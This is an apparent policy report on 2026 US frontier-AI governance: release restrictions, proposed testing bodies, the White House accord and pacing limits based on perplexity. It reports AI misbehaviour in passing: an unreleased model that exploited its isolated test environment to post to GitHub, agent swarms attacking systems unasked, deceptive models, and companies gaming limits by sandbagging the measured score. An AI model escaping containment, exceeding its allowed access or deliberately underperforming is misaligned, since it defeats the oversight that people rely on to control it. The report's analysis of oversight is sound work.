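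He had set out the reasoning in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He wrote that no single measure amounts to a licence, but that together the measures let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argued that the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos showed every developer what could happen to a company that displeased the government, so when officials asked OpenAI two weeks later to restrict GPT-5.6, the request was voluntary in name only.

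Critics on the right had reached similar conclusions. On the day OpenAI limited its launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic", as quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

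There is still no licence in the strict sense, because a developer that refused to submit a model would not break the order. The public evidence for Conner's argument is also fairly thin, mainly one forced withdrawal and one restricted launch. But it is hard to imagine a large American laboratory ignoring a White House request after June. For these companies, the system probably works much like licensing, but without the published standards, reasons and appeals that normally come with it. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can read the FAA's rules before it designs an aeroplane. The administration, however, decided not to publish the AI framework it finished in early August, so only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

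This is awkward for Altman, who asked for licences in 2023, and for Amodei, who still wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that Anthropic had argued for such a power, but described the June version as arbitrary and imposed only after release. A person can support government authority over frontier models without supporting this use of it.

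### The case for partnership

The NSA knows things about hacking that no private company or international inspector is likely to know. It breaks into foreign networks, helps defend American ones, and can compare a model's abilities with secret information about both. Publishing such a test would help attackers, so some secrecy is justified. The America First Policy Institute argues that early access helps the government protect citizens and infrastructure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark like the one the order creates. Congress may be able to build on the NSA's work if it later passes a law on frontier models.

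The democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If three companies each wrote their own rules for military use of AI, the public would have no say in any of them. Hegseth had a point when he complained about "unelected tech executives", however badly he treated Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

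This argument is strongest for decisions about particular military operations. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, where the people at risk are voters, who may never find out. It is also weaker where a company thinks its product doesn't work. Anthropic was in a better position than the Pentagon to know how Claude fails, and a manufacturer can warn against an unsafe use without making its customer's decisions.

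The third reason for partnership is deterrence, which Amodei's coalition also relies on. Private companies make the best American models, so the armed forces can get them only if a company sells them. This is a good reason to supply the Pentagon, but it doesn't settle what limits a supplier should insist on.

### Weak checks on the president

Voters can hold the government accountable only if they, or somebody acting for them, can see what it does. Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside validates these decisions. Senators including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for answers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

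Conner warns that an administration could, for example, give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make it difficult to find out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials who can block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over what its models may output.

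Courts offer some protection, but they are slow. Just Security, a legal website, predicted that courts would immediately block any mandatory permitting scheme that lacked a plausible legal basis. In June, however, the government kept two models off the market for 19 days, and a lawsuit over the designation that Hegseth signed in March was still going on in November. By the time an AI company wins in court, its model may be out of date.

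Conner would let the president keep some power to restrict dangerous models, but under a clear, temporary authority from Congress, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. That seems better than leaving release decisions entirely to companies, because a model like Mythos could do great damage before Congress could act. The voluntary White House accord of September does not include the checks Conner proposes.

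### The "race with China" in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how AI companies spent years telling the US government that their technology would decide its contest with China. According to a *New Yorker* report it cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

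Other companies soon used the same argument. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, claimed that it would let China take the lead.

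OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. The company cited the race with China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training. Amodei has used the race mainly to argue for export controls. Google's announcement about its weapons principles referred to a global competition for AI leadership. The same rivalry has served as a reason for both more regulation and less. This suggests that people in Washington should examine each proposal closely before accepting China as the justification.

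Transformer argues that the companies have misread China. AI+, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 refers to AGI only cautiously, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government can change its priorities quickly. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and supported some of the organisations that shaped American export controls, though the article criticises both.

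The rhetoric may make the rivalry worse. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, with an opening line that described a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but the effect is plausible. Chinese officials who hear that American laboratories work with the NSA on offensive hacking have an obvious reason to distrust their proposals for joint safety rules.

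The companies' success in Washington has also hurt them. They persuaded officials that frontier AI was a strategic asset, and governments commonly control who may buy strategic assets.

### What other countries can lose

The order of 12 June covered every foreign national, so a British hospital or a Japanese bank lost access to Fable along with everyone in China. None of these customers had broken a rule, and their governments had no vote on the decision. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution in India, discusses the consequences for other countries' control over their own AI. A government that relies on an American model for its tax office or cyberdefences now has to plan for the possibility that US officials will cut off its access.

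Some customers abroad may choose Chinese models over American ones. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies sell competing models. Once a customer has downloaded an open Chinese model, neither the Chinese nor the US government can easily take it away. American models may be better, but a slightly worse model that is certain to remain available could be the safer choice for an essential service.

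The withdrawal also makes it harder to persuade other democracies to join Amodei's coalition, because they have seen the United States cut off access in an afternoon. They would have good reason to ask for a treaty guarantee of access before joining, and perhaps for copies of the models in their own countries.

American secrecy would hinder an international inspectorate. The NSA's test is classified, so foreign inspectors could not repeat it or check its results. A laboratory might also need the US government's permission to show them an unreleased model. According to Conner, one question the unpublished framework leaves open is whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

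## A US-led testing body: the plans of summer 2026

Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, while the Trump administration was restricting new models case by case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis each published a plan for a permanent testing system. All three plans start in the United States, cover only the most capable models, and leave development to the companies already doing it. They differ most over what should happen to a model that fails the tests.

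The leaders had met heads of government at the G7 summit in France in June and had not agreed there either. According to TechRound, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to set standards, Sam Altman stressed broad access, and Hassabis called for an international technical body that would update its standards every quarter.

### Amodei's mandatory tests

Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in his June essay, and Anthropic (2026) published the proposed rules alongside it as its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. About 2,900 of the H100 chips in the earlier worked example could do that much training in 100 days, so small firms would be exempt mainly because of the financial conditions.

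Covered companies would have to test for four dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models, and be free to publish its disagreements. Companies would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident.

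Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model. It offers lawmakers a range of options and says they could begin with a lighter approach. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the plan more firmly than Anthropic did, as an agency that could block a release from day one. The framework also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or barring it from acting on its own opinion of a model's risks. Those limits look sensible, given that the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos two days after it published the framework.

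### Hassabis's industry-funded body

On 14 July Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, and AI companies would provide most of its money so that it could afford first-rate researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, and suggested appointing winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

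The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. At first, their developers would volunteer them for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, and would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Companies would help write the early tests. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

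Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily, but that there had to be a clear and precise roadmap to mandatory rules.

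Under Hassabis's plan, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories "if deemed necessary", but he again does not say who would decide or whether a laboratory could refuse. Neither OpenAI's June plan nor Anthropic's gives a testing body that role.

### Altman's evaluation without a veto

Altman's plan spans two documents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, deals with American law. It proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before releasing them to the public.

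CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's domestic plan therefore doesn't fit Axios's comparison, which describes all three leaders as proposing bodies that can limit access to dangerous systems.

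In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's document for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. That capacity was doubtful. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods were ready, companies would for a time face neither state laws on those risks nor working federal rules.

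Altman set out the international half of the plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He called for a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He thought the forum could also protect laboratories from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but under OpenAI's own blueprint the government's testing office could not stop a release.

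Kahn reports that Altman called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, used the same word the day after the proposal appeared, but still recommended CAISI as the centre of federal testing (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). By 15 September OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman may have lost patience with Congress. He told Axios that after testifying in 2023 he had expected it to pass a basic framework (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

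### One model under the different rules

Suppose an American company earns $5 billion a year from AI and has trained a new model with 10^26 operations. The model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and users can easily bypass its safeguards.

Under Anthropic's framework, a company knows before training starts that the rules will apply. It tests the model itself and publishes a summary when releasing it. If its independent evaluator concludes that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards, the government agency can seek a fine, stop the company from deploying further models until it fixes the problem, or, in an extreme case, restrict a model already in use. Congress could choose to leave these decisions to a judge, although the agency could still get a temporary order when the danger is imminent.

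The framework doesn't set a waiting period before a model's release, so the agency might be acting after the public already has the model. The FAA, by contrast, certifies aircraft before they enter service. If Congress adopts the limit on the agency's discretion, the agency can't object to a model that both the company and a qualified evaluator have properly assessed as safe, even if the agency's own experts disagree.

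Under Hassabis's plan, a company learns from benchmark scores that it has a frontier model, after much of the training is done. In the voluntary period, it can send the model to the standards body, which tests it for biological threats with help from federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. If the model fails, the company can still release it, but would have to explain the decision to the public and to a government that had shown in June what it was willing to do. In the mandatory period, the same result keeps the model out of the American market, and the company can't release it while a court considers the matter. Hassabis doesn't mention fines or appeals.

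So Amodei's system would be stricter at first, but Hassabis's finished system could be a more reliable barrier than the lighter versions of Anthropic's system. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company could release the model with CAISI's bad report attached, and would face public criticism and perhaps lawsuits.

### What the American market can't reach

Hassabis says the tests could apply to all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. Foreign companies would comply because they wanted American customers. Kahn compares this with medicines, where regulators in many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. If the tests were good enough, other governments might likewise adopt the results and save the cost of repeating the tests.

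A Chinese company with no American sales would lose nothing by ignoring the body. Axios reported that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 reached the frontier in July. An American ban might keep US cloud companies from offering such a model, but an attacker in the United States could probably still find a copy. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities. His plan's only response to this is the hope that other countries will adopt similar rules.

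Anthropic's financial thresholds might not cover a developer that spent less than $1 billion a year on research and earned little because it gave its model away, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic expects that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on models' capabilities.

A market rule also wouldn't cover models that nobody sells. Kahn notes that a government could develop a powerful AI for military use outside the system. A company can also use a model inside its own laboratory for months, which is already risky. OpenAI had to pause its use of an unreleased model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its isolated test environment to post a result on GitHub. Hassabis's review would come shortly before release, too late to catch this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans are better on this point. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially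 riskier than the public ones, and OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine highly capable internal systems periodically.

Altman would instead offer access to American technology as an incentive. That could attract countries without frontier labs of their own, unless the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos has put them off.

### Capture by the largest companies

Three of the richest AI companies are asking for rules they would help write. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Kahn quoted the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap".

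Part of the objection is that a startup would have to pay for lawyers, security teams and contacts in government before it could compete, while the leading companies already have them. Khan says OpenAI's audits and evaluations could become a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier tier. The usual reply is that small developers are exempt. This is fairly convincing for Anthropic's plan, since a company spending $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. Hassabis's benchmarks have no such financial test, so a small team that found a cheap way to build a frontier model would face the same review as Google, although an industry fund could pay for the review.

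The leading companies' influence over the tests is harder to deal with. They employ most of the people who know how to test these models, and they could favour tests that their own products pass easily. Khan argues that a body which keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She wants the body to consult the public and give reasons for each change, as American agencies must when they make binding rules.

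The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, suggests that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who define what "safe" means. Anthropic would have the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Either measure would help, and Hassabis could add both to his plan without changing its basic design.

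Another criticism, from the American advocacy group ARI, is that none of the current proposals requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is true of OpenAI's blueprint but less fair to Anthropic's framework, which would let the government act when an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe. However, Anthropic presents that power as one possible approach.

### FINRA's record

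FINRA is an awkward model for people who want strict oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which isn't neutral because it advises lawyers in securities disputes, of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it.

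The Council on Foreign Relations paper adds a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also notes that FINRA has never had to protect findings that were national-security secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

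Hassabis's defenders can reply that government agencies have problems too. The FAA drew criticism over the 737 MAX, and CAISI lost its director within months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred an industry body to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn concludes that FINRA may not be the best model, but may be the closest thing to regulation that the Trump administration will accept.

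That is a reasonable political argument for starting with such a body. But FINRA can fine a dishonest broker afterward, and investors can often get their money back, while nobody can recall a released virus. An AI body as lenient as FINRA's critics describe would be much more dangerous than FINRA, so the power to keep a failed model off the market matters more than the power to fine.

### Would China accept an American referee?

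According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign companies to comply. China had already responded to the June talks by calling for a global AI organisation open to all countries, instead of one led by the United States. President Xi Jinping then supported open-source AI in a July speech in Shanghai and offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries.

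China might still copy useful tests without recognising the American body's authority. China's leaders have their own reasons to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and the tests would be easier to copy if they were published. This arrangement would be much looser than Hassabis's shared global framework, because neither side could be sure that the other was applying the tests honestly.

Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations expect even close allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry set international standards. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall and other academics accept that Altman's forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but they want an international agency. According to SiliconANGLE, Brookings Institution analysts argued that the G7 should take up the companies'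 offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

### How far the leaders had moved

In January Hassabis was still describing an international CERN-style project to finish AGI jointly. His July essay doesn't mention CERN. Under its plan, laboratories would compete as before, but a body would test their models at the point of release, and a coordinated slowdown would be possible. He presents the body as provisional, calling American action a "first step" and a "starting point" for shared international standards, but he says nothing about a later merger of the laboratories. He hasn't renounced the joint project, and he still writes of bringing the best minds together, but he doesn't explain how the testing body would lead to it.

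Altman still cited the IAEA as a reference, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. Axios calls his forum "an IAEA for AI", but it only loosely resembles the authority he proposed in 2023, which would have inspected systems and restricted their deployment. The forum would set standards and reward those who followed them. SiliconANGLE notes that outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centres where companies train their models. In its blueprint, OpenAI hopes that a network of national safety institutes will eventually help governments check whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. Lehane describes federal legislation as a foundation for the international effort, but he doesn't say that an inspectorate will follow.

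Amodei's position had changed less, because he had wanted testing since 2023 and would coordinate the tests through his proposed coalition of democracies. But he presents the FAA model as suitable only for the current stage of AI.

### From a federal body to a private one

For a few weeks Hassabis's plan seemed likely to become policy. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission would have overseen the new body, as it supervises FINRA.

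The draft executive order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027.

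The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The plan is considerably weaker than Hassabis's proposal. Without the legal backing that FINRA has, a private authority could not keep a model that failed its tests off the American market, and a company that disagreed with its decision could leave the authority.

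The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. The group didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first evaluations. Some people in the industry worried that these developers would have little say in standards that might later apply to them.

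## Slowing development by agreement

The testing bodies proposed in the summer of 2026 would help decide whether a finished model was safe to release, but would mostly leave its developer free to start on a stronger one. By September, Amodei and Altman were both saying that development itself needed to slow down. They agreed much less about what to limit, and neither fully explained how a company or country would know that its rivals were slowing down too.

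### From a pause mechanism to a petition

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It did not propose an immediate pause.

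In July the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, went much further in a report called *Plan A*. The report recommends that the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The pace would be about as slow as in Hassabis's joint project, but several companies in several countries would go on developing AI separately. They would be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the report's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen.

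People inside the companies were more cautious. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, which they said the world lacked. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later and did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

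Altman told reporters that week that OpenAI had helped word the statement and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On a podcast he said that developers might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Delaying a model's release may be enough to give hospitals and banks time to improve their defences. Amodei's main worry is that developers won't understand their own systems, and addressing that worry also requires slowing the work inside the laboratory.

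### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His other reason was the speed of recursive self-improvement.

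Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (making models reliably do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reply to people who ask why he did not support a pause earlier, but it also means a delay is worth much less if companies spend it on new products.

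His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
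3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as a possible evaluator. The evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, an arrangement he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

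The second step may conflict with American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A pact to hold back new models could look like a cartel cutting supply to keep prices up. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would put a speed limit on AI that can improve itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that a country would lose little strategic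 advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

That last claim is true only if the other side also slows down. If a developer is three months ahead and slows to half speed alone, its rival gains half a month's progress every month and catches up after six months. If both work at half speed, the leader keeps the same advantage in capability, and the rival takes twice as long to reach the leader's current level.

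Axios calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so nobody can rely on a promise without enforcement. The companies may be in an easier position. Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everybody joined it, and if his competitors feel the same way, each would rather slow down together than win a dangerous race. They would then need reliable evidence about one another more than penalties. But if even one leading company would rather race ahead while the others waited, an agreement would need penalties too.

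### What the other leaders endorsed

The day after the essay appeared, The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's call. Musk agreed in general terms that AI development should slow down. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said his company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

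Hassabis had backed a slower pace since January, and his July plan allowed for a coordinated slowdown. His support for having a way to slow down does not amount to support for Amodei's three steps.

### The White House accord

More leading American developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence than any other such document, but it does not limit the speed of development. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

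The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

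None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The text leaves room to turn the measures into law later, though.

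The accord is still worth something because it commits Meta and xAI, on paper, to outside evaluation. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the accord without seeing how the company trains its models from week to week. The board committee may also be weak. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. And a company could faithfully follow all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it can.

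### Amodei's outline of a law

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei offers Congress an early outline of a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. The first two largely continue Anthropic's June framework. The other three would require Anthropic's competitors to do what Anthropic promised in September, and would regulate the speed of development by federal law for the first time.

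He reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and had taken voluntary first steps towards the other principles. He still opposed a pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thought companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement needs a definition that a court could apply. The share of code that AI writes would be a poor test, though it is easy to count. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June, while people still decided much of what to build and which experiments to run. A law would have to be based on how much of that judgement had passed to AI, or how much AI had sped up research, and companies could argue about either for years.

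### Perplexity as a yardstick

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a different set of limits, on how much more capable than people AI may become. Developers would show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it was far beyond human understanding. Faisal reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's abilities grew.

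The measure they suggested comes from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), which argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, so the quality of a model's predictions is a good measure of progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they would show competitors how far the company had progressed.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, average these logarithms over a long text, change the sign, and take the exponential:

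perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Its perplexity would also be 8 if it gave half of them a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32, because perplexity averages logarithms of the probabilities. A lower score means better predictions. Researchers often use the loss, which is the average before taking the exponential. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08.

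Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would individually adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. These separate promises might raise fewer antitrust problems than a contract between competitors, though lawyers would probably still want to review them.

Unlike the computing thresholds in other proposals, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken when developers learn to train an equally good model with less computing power. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop when they reach the limit, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities work only on a nearly finished model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many possible pacing systems and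 hoped other companies would publish theirs.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic did so on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was the lead author of a well-known 2020 paper showing that loss falls predictably as developers use more data and computing power, so he is unlikely to underrate the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

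Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure those of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Mowshowitz points out that, in OpenAI's own figures, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may have distorted the comparison somewhat, and the company had kept only a small amount of text out of training to test the models on.

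Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 8 on a text of 1,000 tokens. That is three bits of information per token, or 3,000 bits in total. Another company's model predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 1,200 tokens, so it needs only 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7. The second model looks much better even though its predictions are no better. Evaluators could correct for this by counting bits per character, provided that every company used the same text.

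Gaming would be harder to prevent. Companies usually want low perplexity, but a company near a limit would want its model to score worse than its abilities warranted. It could leave the kinds of writing used in the test out of the training data and train the model more on code and mathematics instead. Evaluators could keep the test text secret and change it often, but they would still need to know what data the model was trained on.

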